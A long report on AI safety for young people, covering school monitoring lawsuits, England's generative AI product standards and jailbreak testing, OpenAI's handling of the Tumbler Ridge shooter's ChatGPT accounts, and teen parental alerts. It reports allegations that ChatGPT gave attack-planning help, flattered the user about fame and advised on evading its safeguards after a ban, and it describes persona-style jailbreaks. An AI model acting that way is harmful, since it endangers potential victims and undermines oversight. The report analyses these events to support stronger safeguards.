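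After ending its contract with Gaggle, the Lawrence school district continued monitoring with a similar product, ManagedMethods. It didn't tell the public about the switch but later acknowledged it in court, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents*. Student journalists requested the contracts and emails in October 2025. The district acknowledged the requests but produced no records, and a federal judge ordered it to comply, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*.

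The judge has since ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees, according to Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*. That is more than two thirds of what the district agreed to pay Gaggle. The ruling covers only the records, not whether the monitoring was legal.

In Texas, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation, is suing the Grapevine-Colleyville school district to find out which keywords and websites it monitors or blocks. The institute argues that a district could use its own list to flag subjects it dislikes, such as sexual orientation or Black history. It also cites records showing that software flagged students for opening *Romeo and Juliet* and the book of Genesis.

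The Texas district says that releasing its list of forbidden words would endanger its network. That might justify withholding technical details, but it's hard to see how a hacker could use the list. Students could use it to avoid the filter, which is a better argument for some secrecy, but that doesn't explain why parents shouldn't know what subjects it covers. In its *Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Knight First Amendment Institute asked the court to rule without a trial.

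Replying to the institute's criticism, Amy Bennett of Lightspeed said that the Children's Internet Protection Act requires schools to monitor district devices. O'Daffer and colleagues read the law more narrowly, as requiring web filters, which block pages. They treat alerts that name a student as a separate and more invasive practice. On their reading, a school could comply without buying an alert service.

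The main questions in the Lawrence case, about privacy and the student press, are due to go before a jury in January 2027.

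## England's safety standards for AI in schools

In England, the Department for Education expects suppliers to build a filter, an activity log and alerts into any AI product that pupils use. Its *Generative AI* (2025) introduced these requirements as "expectations" on 22 January 2025. The department revised them on 19 January 2026 and now calls them "standards". Between those dates, it interviewed experts and held discussions in schools with more than 1,000 pupils, according to its slides for *Generative AI in Education* (2026).

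### Suppliers, schools and the law

The Department for Education's revised *Generative AI* (2026) is mainly for companies that develop or sell AI products for schools. Many of these products run on a model from a larger company such as OpenAI or Google, but the company that deals with the school is responsible for making sure the whole product meets the standards, including the parts it didn't make.

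The standards are not law, and they set no penalty for a supplier that ignores them. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Schools*, a minister described them as safeguards that developers "must meet", which overstates their legal force. The law firm Stone King notes in *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards* that the 2026 revision made no substantive change to the requirements to comply with existing legislation. Some of that legislation, including data protection law, binds suppliers. Otherwise, a school's main power is to refuse to buy a product or to write the standards into the contract.

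The filtering and monitoring standards cover only learner-facing products, such as tutoring chatbots and research aids. The security, privacy and testing standards also cover teacher-facing products, such as lesson planners. This division is sensible because a teacher preparing a lesson on Nazi propaganda needs material that a filter for 12-year-olds should block. But it only works if pupils can't get into the teachers' version, so the requirement for secure logins also matters for preventing abusive content.

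### What changed in 2026

| | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Built in or added on top | Built in |
| Log and alerts | Built in or added on top | Part of the product, with no mention of add-ons |
| Safeguarding lead's contact details | Not mentioned | Entered and confirmed before the product goes live |
| Statement of purpose and intended users | Not mentioned | Required |
| Jailbreaking | "Robust protection" | Same wording |
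| Thinking skills, emotional dependence, mental health, manipulation | Not covered | New sections |

With the change to filtering, a school that buys a chatbot no longer has to find a separate filter that can check its replies. But a separate company's filter is more likely to catch what the supplier's own safeguards miss, so schools would be wise to keep their own filter as well.

### Filters, logs and alerts

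An AI product that pupils use should prevent them from generating or accessing harmful content throughout a conversation, and its filter should take context into account. "Make it nastier" is a harmless request when it refers to a villain in a story, but harmful when it refers to an insult aimed at a classmate. The filter should also handle images, several languages, misspellings and abbreviations, and adjust to the pupil's age and needs. If a pupil logs in with a school account on their own phone, the filter has to work there too.

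These requirements address the weaknesses with context and language that ADL and Chu et al. found, but they are hard to meet. The Department for Education acknowledges in *Filtering and monitoring*, its guidance on schools' own systems, that no filter can be 100% effective.

The product should record prompts and replies, and alert "local supervisors" when a pupil accesses or tries to access harmful content. The most serious alerts go to the designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff who leads on protecting pupils from harm. The school enters this person's contact details during setup, and the product should send high-risk alerts within an agreed time.

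The new section on mental health may lead to a lot of alerts, because its signs of distress include references to depression or anxiety and spikes in use at night. A pupil writing an essay about a depressed character could set off an alert, so English schools may get the same kind of false alarm that homework caused in Kansas.

### Jailbreaking and testing

The security standard calls for "robust protection" against jailbreaking by users who want prohibited material. It doesn't define "robust", list types of attack or set a maximum success rate for attacks. A supplier might call a product robust if it refuses 99% of abusive requests, although a persistent pupil could still get it to produce abusive content.

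The government could make the standards more exact by defining a test for school products. The test could fix the number of jailbreak attempts, as the government's AI Security Institute did in 2024, use persona prompts like those pupils can copy from websites, and limit how many attempts may succeed. The department said in 2025 that it had deliberately focused on outcomes and left the methods to suppliers, which keeps the standards from going out of date as methods change. A limit on successful attempts would fit that approach, because a success rate is also an outcome. Testers could keep some questions private so that suppliers couldn't just train their products to pass.

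Suppliers should also test new versions before release, because the model inside a school product can change while its name and appearance stay the same. The new model may have different weak points, as Chang and colleagues found with small models, so a good result last year is limited evidence about this year's model.

Under another new standard, meant to prevent emotional dependence, products should avoid names and avatars that suggest a person, except in short, clearly marked role play such as language practice. This may also help prevent jailbreaking, because a tutor that rarely plays characters may be harder to persuade to play one that has no rules.

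### One message from filter to staff decision

Suppose a 14-year-old is using an AI history tutor that meets the standards. After several questions about wartime propaganda, he asks it to play a character with no rules and write jokes about a named classmate's religion.

1. The filter reads the request together with the earlier messages. The questions about propaganda were schoolwork, but this one targets a real child, so the filter blocks it.
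2. The boy sees a message in plain language explaining why, with a link to guidance or support.
3. The product logs his request and its own response.
4. It alerts the school. The standards don't define "high-risk", so the supplier and the school have to settle in advance whether this goes straight to the safeguarding lead or to a teacher first.
5. The safeguarding lead reads the exchange and asks staff whether there has been trouble between the two pupils. She might arrange for someone to talk to the boy and check on the classmate, or involve the police if she finds threats. She records what she did and the outcome.

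The fifth step is the main advantage over a general chatbot, because it brings in someone who knows both pupils.

The process is weaker when the filter fails. The standards also require an alert when a pupil succeeds in getting harmful content, but if the software didn't recognise the jokes as abuse, it probably won't raise an alert about them. The log would still contain them, but somebody would have to check it, perhaps after the classmate complained.

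### Keeping Children Safe in Education

Schools have a stronger obligation than suppliers. The Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education*, first published in 2015 and reissued every year, is statutory guidance on protecting pupils. The education secretary, Bridget Phillipson (2026), told Parliament that all schools and colleges in England must have regard to it, meaning they must take it into account. Inspectors also check schools against it, according to the education technology firm Eduverse in *England — Keeping children safe in education 2026 (online safety chapter)*.

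The 2026 edition of the guidance has applied since 1 September. According to SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026*, it refers schools to the product standards for how filtering and monitoring apply to generative AI, but still uses their old name, "expectations". Eduverse notes that nobody can enforce the guidance directly against suppliers, and that it affects them through their contracts with schools. A supplier can therefore ignore the product standards without breaking the guidance, but a school that buys its product may have to explain to an inspector why it thought the product was safe.

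The 2025 edition told schools to review their filtering and monitoring regularly. According to Browne Jacobson's *KCSiE 2026*, they must now do so at least once every academic year. The senior leader responsible for these systems carries out the review, with help from the safeguarding lead and IT staff. Schools must also check that filtering works on all internet-connected devices in all relevant locations, and keep a record.

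The department's separate filtering and monitoring standards already called for annual reviews, so a school that followed them has little new to do. They also call for a review whenever a school introduces a new AI tool or there is a major software update. These extra reviews are at least as important as the annual one, because Grok began producing antisemitic output within a day of a change to its instructions. To prevent some false alarms, the standards also suggest that teachers warn colleagues before teaching a topic likely to cause unusual activity in the logs.

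The 2026 edition also covers abuse that doesn't involve a school product. SWGfL reports that the edition's term "nudes and semi-nudes" includes images made entirely by AI. In a case like Lancaster's, an English school would have a named person responsible for dealing with the report. A victim or a worried friend would therefore have a specific person to tell, though there is no guarantee that the person would act.

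The guidance has been weaker on hate. In *Keeping children safe in education 2026 Government consultation response* (2026), the Department for Education acknowledges complaints that the guidance lacked references to racism, antisemitism and anti-Muslim sentiment. The department strengthened the section on teaching pupils about hate and extremism, and will consider further changes after a review of antisemitism.

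In the same consultation, 64% of those who answered supported referring schools to the department's AI policy and resources, and 5% opposed it. But only 35% said the addition gave sufficient clarity and support for managing the risks, while 23% said it didn't and the rest had no view or thought the question didn't apply to them. Some wanted clearer expectations in the guidance itself instead of links to other documents. The department warned that coordinated and incomplete responses may have skewed some results, but *Schools 'desperate' for clearer AI guidance* (Jordan, 2026) reports similar complaints from a parliamentary hearing in September 2026.

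### Who checks suppliers' claims

At present, suppliers mostly vouch for their own products. Nine days after the revised standards came out, Teachmate (2026), which makes an AI platform for teachers, announced that it met them. Two of its executives had helped the department develop the standards, which gave it a head start. Rachel Urquhart of Oak National Academy, which provides lesson materials and an AI lesson assistant, went further in *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards*.

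Suppliers' safety claims may be true, but schools can't easily check them because few have staff who could test a chatbot against jailbreaks. The EDDS Institute told Parliament in written evidence that current checks rely on suppliers' own reports and documents, which don't show whether a system operates safely in real conditions. It also argued that schools are responsible for safety but lack reliable information about the products.

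The government now plans to certify ed tech products. In October, *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* (Kenney, 2026) reported that few details were available. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by 10 November ministers had decided that the department would run the scheme and that taking part could become a legal requirement if too few companies joined. The proposals cover AI tutoring tools, according to *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (Tes, 2026).

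Certification would help most if assessors tried to get past the products' safeguards. If they only read suppliers' documents, the EDDS Institute's criticism would still apply, and schools might trust a certificate more than they should.

There seems to be no published evidence yet that the standards have reduced abuse, or that products claiming to meet them resist jailbreaks better than others. The department is working with researchers at Oxford on a guide to what the standards mean in practice, but the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* is for imagined scenarios, which can help explain the standards but not test whether they work. A useful study would try the same jailbreaks on several school products and on the general chatbots they are built from.

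### When pupils use general chatbots

The standards apply to products that companies market or make available for use in schools. The arrangement described above doesn't cover a pupil who opens ChatGPT with a personal account, and the safeguarding lead won't get an alert from the chatbot. This could be a large gap, since general chatbots handled most of the exchanges in Securly's American data. No comparable figure exists for England.

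On a school laptop, the school's filter can block a chatbot's website, and monitoring software may record what the pupil types. Filtering individual replies is harder. *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2026), guidance from the online safety charity SWGfL, recommends filters that analyse the meaning of a page as well as its web address. It also advises schools to ask how their filter handles encrypted traffic, because encryption can prevent the filter from checking a chatbot's replies.

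The school has neither safeguard when a pupil uses a phone on mobile data. The pupil then depends on the chatbot company, which may offer a version for teenagers, and on the Online Safety Act. The Act requires services to protect children from harmful content, including bullying. But according to the department, it covers generative AI services only if they let users share content with each other or search live websites.

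In November 2026 the education minister Paul Waugh said that AI chatbots should not be used in schools, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). He presumably meant general chatbots, since the product standards list tutoring chatbots among the accepted uses. Keeping general chatbots off school devices would direct pupils to products with alerts, at least during lessons. But SWGfL's guidance cites a 2010 finding by Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, that pupils in schools with "locked down" internet systems were more vulnerable overall, because they had too few chances to learn to manage risks themselves. That finding is about websites and predates ChatGPT by 12 years, but pupils who can't use a general chatbot at school can still use one at home, without a teacher to help.

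## The Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT accounts

OpenAI may be the only organisation able to notice signs of danger in conversations on a personal ChatGPT account. In June 2025 it noticed such signs in the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a town in northern British Columbia. It banned the account but didn't tell the police, and eight months later the teenager killed eight people.

### From the ban to the courts

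The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) first reported that OpenAI's leaders had decided not to alert Canadian police about the user's messages. Over several days in June 2025, the user described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, and an automated system flagged the messages. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the leaders to contact the police.

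The user then opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI says it didn't know about that account until after the attack.

On 10 February 2026 the shooter, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. She also wounded 27 people, according to *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted the force only after the attack, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account after attack* (2026).

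In April, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, apologised in the town's local newspaper, writing that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not told the police about the banned account. The families of seven victims sued the company and Altman the same month. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that 30 more people who had been at the school, including students and teachers, sued on 2 September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had walked away from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). His government filed its own suit in October.

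On 3 December a federal judge in San Francisco refused to keep the shooter's conversations secret. On 6 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, and on 8 December the plaintiffs filed amended complaints that quote the conversations. The court will hear OpenAI's request on 11 February 2027 and has not yet ruled on whether the company is liable.

### How OpenAI reviewed the first account

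O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, described the review of the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the attack. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. They found that the user had broken OpenAI's rules, which led to the ban, but they found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for telling the police.

OpenAI told the Journal that it also weighs users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. Owen and Hayes (2026) report in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that the company argued "over-enforcement" could harm young people if officers arrived unannounced. They call that concern "not entirely unreasonable", but don't think a company should settle it alone.

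The early stages of this process worked: software detected the messages, and some of the people who read them recognised the danger. The failure was in deciding what to do next. OpenAI has more or less conceded this, since O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account under its newer criteria.

It is difficult to tell from a chat log that an attack is imminent. The attack may be eight months away, and even a user planning one in two days may never mention a date. Imminence is a sensible test for an officer deciding whether to break down a door. But requiring it before telling the police anything deprives them of the months in which they would have the most time to talk to the person, contact the family or check for guns.

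"Credible" is also hard to judge because OpenAI and the police each had only part of the information. OpenAI's reviewers could read the messages, but they had no way of knowing that local police, who hadn't seen the messages, had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. The plaintiffs say the user had told ChatGPT about being a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, so the RCMP could probably have identified the user.

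Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police already had reasons to worry, and temporarily taking the guns away had not prevented it. OpenAI may not have been the only one to stay silent. US prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy, alleging that she chatted with the shooter for months and agreed not to call the police.

### The return of a banned user

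A person whose account is banned can open another. A ban still deters someone who wants a few racist jokes and can't be bothered to start again. It does much less to deter someone who is planning violence, and it can make matters worse, because the user learns that the company has noticed and the company can no longer track them.

OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who come back, including people banned for violent activity, but O'Leary acknowledged that it missed the shooter's second account. The company discovered that account only after the shooter's name became public, then gave it to the police. OpenAI's published policy of closing a banned person's other accounts didn't help, because the company can close only the accounts it knows about.

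Without the connection between the accounts, a reviewer could also have mistaken a violent story on the second account for the work of a new user who liked dark fiction. Knowing about the ban would have given the reviewer good reason to treat the story as more of the same behaviour. A fictional frame can get a model to write things it would otherwise refuse.

Stricter checks for banned users who return would have drawbacks. Families share computers, so blocking every account that resembles a banned one would lock out banned users' siblings. Checking everyone's identity would mean collecting documents from hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. O'Leary's promise to concentrate on the highest-risk offenders is more sensible. Accounts that OpenAI has banned for violence after a human review must be a tiny fraction of the total, so the company can look much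 harder for those users.

OpenAI could also have reviewed old bans. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun working with outside experts on its referral criteria "several months ago", which would mean the work began before the attack. If the looser criteria were in force by then, OpenAI could have applied them to people it had recently banned for violence, and by its own account this user would have met them. O'Leary mentions no such review in the letter. It would have taken fairly little work, since the reviewers had already read the messages once.

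### What the plaintiffs allege

NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) describes the amended complaints, which allege that ChatGPT wrote fictional scenes of mass killing that closely resembled the later attack, gave practical help with planning, and flattered the user with the idea of becoming famous for a shooting. The plaintiffs say it treated more than 100 questions about explosives and gun modifications as routine. They also allege that, after the ban, it congratulated the user on coming back and explained how to avoid attention. According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*, the magazine Mother Jones had also reported in September that ChatGPT advised the shooter on getting round its safeguards.

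The last allegation is unusual in the history of jailbreaking because the advice allegedly came from the model itself, whereas DAN's users copied their prompts from other people. It is hard to think of a good reason for a chatbot to help someone escape notice when they have just mentioned a ban for violent content. A developer could train a model to refuse such help without making it less useful to novelists.

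The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the RCMP and that the company rejected the recommendation twice, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Bond reports that the September complaints blamed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, or someone who answered to him, and said that Altman had ratified the decision. The plaintiffs made this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for what plaintiffs believe but can't yet prove.

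Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the original decision. He said that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no role. OpenAI added in its December motion that Altman wasn't involved and that it had not been protecting its valuation or a future share offering. The Journal's reporting supports the claim that some staff wanted to contact the police, but it doesn't establish who overruled them or why.

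The plaintiffs suggest in their amended complaint that OpenAI had a motive not to refer the user to police, because it would have had to hand over logs that showed ChatGPT coaching the user. They haven't proved that this influenced anyone. But a company that reports a user for what they said to its chatbot may also be giving the police evidence of how the chatbot replied. That conflict of interest exists whatever happened in June 2025, and it is a reason not to leave the decision entirely to the company.

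### OpenAI's defence of ChatGPT

In its motion of 6 December, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. EconoTimes took these figures from the motion, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) cites them from TechCrunch's report. OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and said that more than 10,000 messages did not mention the school or any plaintiff.

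The refusals are good evidence that the safety training often worked, but the lawsuits are about the times it didn't, and the refusals are little help in understanding those. Given the number of messages, ChatGPT must also have answered more prompts than it refused, although many of the prompts it answered may have been harmless.

The figure is also awkward for OpenAI because 1,800 refusals make a very noticeable pattern. The published total doesn't show how many came from each account or how many involved violence. But if even a few hundred concerned violence on the second account, it is hard to see why they didn't prompt a review of that account.

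OpenAI's filing also says that the shooter used other chatbots. *OpenAI Says Teen School Shooter Used Grok, Other AI Chatbots* (Mekelburg, 2026) reports that in October 2025 she asked ChatGPT to gather everything it remembered about her so that she could give it to another AI model. In at least one conversation, she indicated that she was using Grok to avoid OpenAI's safety features, and she complained that Grok would have done something ChatGPT had just refused to do. OpenAI says that her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90% after she disliked that autumn's updates.

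The evidence for this comes from what the shooter told ChatGPT, not from Grok's records, and Grok's owner did not immediately respond to Mekelburg's request for comment. If it is true, OpenAI's refusals had some effect but partly moved the problem to a competitor, and neither company could see the whole problem. Even then, the claims about ChatGPT's replies would remain unanswered. A heavy user who cuts back by 90% can still have many conversations, and the plaintiffs quote one about school shootings from the day of the attack.

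### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

OpenAI's main legal argument is that it had no duty to warn anyone about a crime someone else might commit. American law generally imposes no such duty on bystanders but makes exceptions for some relationships. The best-known exception covers psychotherapists. California's Supreme Court established it in 1976, after a patient told a university therapist that he meant to kill a woman the therapist could have identified, and then killed her. OpenAI says it has no comparable "special duty to warn".

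The comparison with a therapist favours OpenAI in several respects. A therapist has professional training and has agreed to treat each of a limited number of patients, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users it has never met. The therapist's duty also depends on a serious threat against an identifiable person, which explains why OpenAI stresses how many messages never mentioned the school or a plaintiff.

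By the end of June 2025, however, OpenAI was more than an ordinary bystander, because it had read the messages, debated them and judged them bad enough to close the account. A court could decide that a company that has gone that far must also take reasonable care over what it does next. But such a rule could reward companies for not reviewing messages, because if the duty begins when an employee reads a message, a company can reduce its legal risk by employing fewer reviewers.

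The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. The second claim concerns what ChatGPT allegedly did, so OpenAI could still be liable even if the court finds it had no duty to warn anyone.

McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI responds to that part on free speech grounds, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games. NPR adds that OpenAI relies on users' "right to receive information and ideas". The argument is most persuasive for the violent stories, since a publisher isn't normally liable when a reader of crime novels commits a crime. It is weaker for personal advice, because a novel is the same for every reader and can't respond to someone who has just said they were banned for violent content.

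Both sides have so far quoted the parts of the conversations that suit them, so judging their claims requires the full logs. OpenAI wanted the conversations kept secret because of the RCMP's investigation, a US law on stored communications and British Columbia's privacy law. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three reasons as insufficient and ordered the conversations released. Neither the RCMP nor any other public body in British Columbia had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported the order two days later. Corley allowed the parties to black out instructions for making weapons and references to third parties. The parties are still negotiating over the complete logs, so the public has seen only the excerpts in the filings.

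### Reports that the law requires and reports that it allows

Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible. If the provider learns only that someone may be planning such an offence, it may report this but does not have to. In 2024, Congress extended the duty to report to cover the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking.

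A company that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*. Those maximums apply to services with at least 100 million monthly users, and smaller ones face lower limits. The law doesn't require companies to search for the material, only to report it once they know about it.

Federal law allows companies to report threats of violence but doesn't require them to. Under the text published by FindLaw, a provider may disclose communications to a government body if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. This provision is part of the stored communications law that OpenAI cited in court, and Corley found that the company hadn't shown that the law covers ChatGPT. If the law doesn't cover ChatGPT, its limits on disclosure don't apply, but OpenAI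 still has no federal duty to report.

OpenAI would have had to report a single abusive picture of a child if the user had uploaded one in June 2025, but it could choose whether to report several days of messages about gun violence.

There are some good reasons for treating child sexual abuse material and descriptions of shootings differently. Possessing the abuse material is itself a crime, and software can recognise known pictures by their digital fingerprints. Describing a shooting is usually legal, and working out whether the writer means it takes judgment. Companies also send child abuse reports to NCMEC, which sorts them before passing them on. There is no such organisation for possible shootings, so a company must decide for itself whether to call the police.

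A reporting duty can create a lot of sorting work. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025. Staff escalated more than 53,000 of them, about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

Reports with some connection to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is easy to misread. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks it down as follows, in rounded numbers.

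| AI-related reports in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI services, with no information the police could act on | 1.1 million |
| Users who put an existing abuse file into an AI tool without written instructions | 145,000 |
| Too little information to tell how anyone had used AI | 133,000 |
| Users who tried to generate abuse material from an uploaded file | 30,000 |
| Other companies' discoveries in training data | 12,000 |
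| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |

Amazon found its material by scanning the data it used to train AI models. According to Stanford CIS, discussing a Bloomberg investigation, the reports concerned known pictures of real victims, so they were not evidence that anyone had made new ones with AI. Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is still roughly five times the 2024 figure. Some of that growth could come from companies looking harder.

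A duty to report also doesn't guarantee a useful report. More than 10% of the reports from technology companies in 2025 lacked the information NCMEC needed to work out where the offence took place. NCMEC names 12 companies that left out this information in more than half their reports, including xAI, the chatbot company Character Technologies, and Lightspeed Systems, which sells monitoring software to schools. NCMEC says xAI's and Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

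A similar law for violent threats would probably have the same weakness, but worse. If companies face a large fine for failing to report a threat and no penalty for sending a useless report, they will report almost everything. Police would then have to read a great many messages carefully, without an organisation like NCMEC to read them first.

### What OpenAI and Canada changed

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa two weeks after the attack. According to O'Leary's letter, sent two days later, mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. The company had also made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police, local sources of help for users in distress, better detection of people who return after a ban, and regular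 checks on the thresholds for automatic flags.

The change to the criteria matters most because it addresses OpenAI's stated reason for not referring the account. But when the first lawsuits arrived in April, the company still described its policy as notifying the police of "an imminent and credible risk". If reviewers take "imminent" literally, they could again decide not to refer an account, as they did in June 2025. OpenAI says this wouldn't happen, but outsiders can't verify that.

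A commentary in The Tyee (2026) argues more broadly that OpenAI will still make the same kind of decision alone and will merely send the result to the RCMP faster, which it calls "the same unaccountable architecture with a faster trigger". That undersells the changes a little, because a faster referral matters a lot in an emergency. But the commentary is right that nobody outside the company reviews the cases OpenAI decides not to refer.

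The Government of Canada (2026) introduced the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, on 10 June. The bill would require chatbot services to assess and reduce the risk that users encounter harmful content, including content that incites violence or hatred. They would also have to protect children and publish plans explaining how they deal with risks. A new Digital Safety Commission could audit companies, order them to comply and impose financial penalties.

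The bill does not require AI companies to report violent content to the police, which is the rule British Columbia most wanted after the attack. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, welcomed the bill but noted this omission, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The omission is consistent with the advice Owen and Hayes gave ministers in February. They warned that mandatory reporting would make companies monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that is hard to reconcile with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. They also warned that reports would come only at the last moment, when better design might have prevented the danger earlier.

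### Whether platforms should refer more users

The strongest reason for a lower reporting threshold is that the police can check information that a company can't. In this case, they knew about the earlier visits and the guns. An officer who received the messages could have quickly connected them to those facts, which OpenAI's reviewers could not have learned from the chat.

More referrals would also mean more mistakes, because real threats are so rare that most alarming messages come from people who will never hurt anyone. A mistaken referral can do serious harm. The Florida boy who asked ChatGPT how to kill a friend was taken to the county jail, although he said he was trolling. Sending armed officers to a distressed teenager's home may put the teenager in more danger.

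Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, points out that technology companies handle almost everything people write, including emails, text messages and stored documents. A duty to report suspicious chatbot conversations could easily spread to all of these, so the privacy risk extends beyond chatbots. Geist would first require companies to disclose their standards for contacting the police and publish yearly totals of their reports. If the standards proved too strict, the government could then help write uniform ones.

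People may also stop being honest. Someone with violent thoughts who believes a chatbot will call the police could say nothing, or switch to a model that runs on a home computer and reports to nobody. The Oklahoma student who stopped searching for personal things on her school laptop reacted similarly. If OpenAI's account is right, refusals alone led the Tumbler Ridge shooter to turn to Grok. A chatbot can at least advise a candid user to get help. But the shooter reportedly received that advice more than 500 times, so keeping people talking has limited value if only the chatbot responds.

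These objections are strong against a law that makes companies report every violent message, but much weaker against referring this account. The user had described gun violence over several days, and employees who read the messages wanted to call the police. A reporting threshold could be low enough to cover this case without covering every crime writer or angry teenager.

OpenAI could go some way towards this without reading any more conversations. When its trained investigators recommend a referral, the company could make it unless a senior person records a reason for refusing. An outside expert could review those refusals every few months. OpenAI could also stop requiring that violence be imminent before it refers users who return after a ban. A clearinghouse with mental health staff could take cases that are worrying but not urgent, so that police would not have to make the first visit.

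How many false reports this would produce depends on how many referrals OpenAI's investigators recommended and its leaders refused in 2025, a number OpenAI hasn't published. If there were only a handful, following the investigators' advice would have led to few false reports. But there may have been hundreds, nearly all about people who went on to harm nobody, and this case may stand out only in hindsight. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained to Bond that nobody examines AI companies' safety systems except those who profit from the technology. A regulator with the power to ask for the number of refused referrals could find it out.

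## Teen accounts and alerts to parents

When a 14-year-old says something alarming to a chatbot, it is usually better to tell a parent than the police. Since September 2025 OpenAI has alerted some parents to signs of danger in their children's ChatGPT conversations, and since January 2026 it has tried to identify minors who didn't give their real age. In August 2026 it built on both measures with ChatGPT for Teens, a version for ages 13 to 17. Researchers who tested that version over the following weeks concluded that nobody under 18 should use it.

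### Linking a parent's account

OpenAI launched its parental controls on 29 September 2025. Either a parent or a teenager could invite the other to link their ChatGPT accounts, and the other had to accept. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), linking automatically reduced graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. Only the parent could switch this protection off. Parents could also block ChatGPT at certain hours and turn off features such as image generation.

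OpenAI also began alerting parents about possible self-harm. When its software detected possible danger, a small team of trained people would review the situation and contact the parent if they saw signs of acute distress. The company admitted that people could deliberately bypass the safeguards and that some alerts would be false alarms.

It has since added alerts about violence and eating disorders. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* listed these triggers in late November 2026.

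| Concern | What can trigger an alert | Who checks it first |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | A serious concern about the teenager's safety | Trained reviewers |
| Eating disorders | Behaviour that could signal a health problem | Trained reviewers |
| Violence | OpenAI permanently closes the account over conversations about violent acts | Process may differ |
| Violence (gradual rollout) | ChatGPT ends a conversation, or OpenAI suspends the account, over a serious concern about harm to others | Process may differ |

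An alert names the type of concern but doesn't include any of the conversation, and parents can't read their child's chats. In August, an OpenAI spokesperson said a trained person reviewed every alert before it went out, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026), which drew on a Mashable report. On the November page, OpenAI promises this review only for alerts about self-harm and eating disorders. If software alone decides when to send some alerts about violence, a teenager's crime story is more likely to trigger one by mistake. A July 2026 update to OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of the launch announcement, says the alerts about banned accounts aren't meant to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger.

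A ban like the one in the Tumbler Ridge case could now lead OpenAI to alert the user's parents if the user were a minor with a linked account. But hate, harassment and sexual images do not trigger alerts. If a boy asked ChatGPT for racist insults about a classmate, OpenAI might ban him without telling his parents, whereas a school product that met England's standards would alert the school. Image generation is on by default, so parents who worry about fake pictures of classmates have to turn it off.

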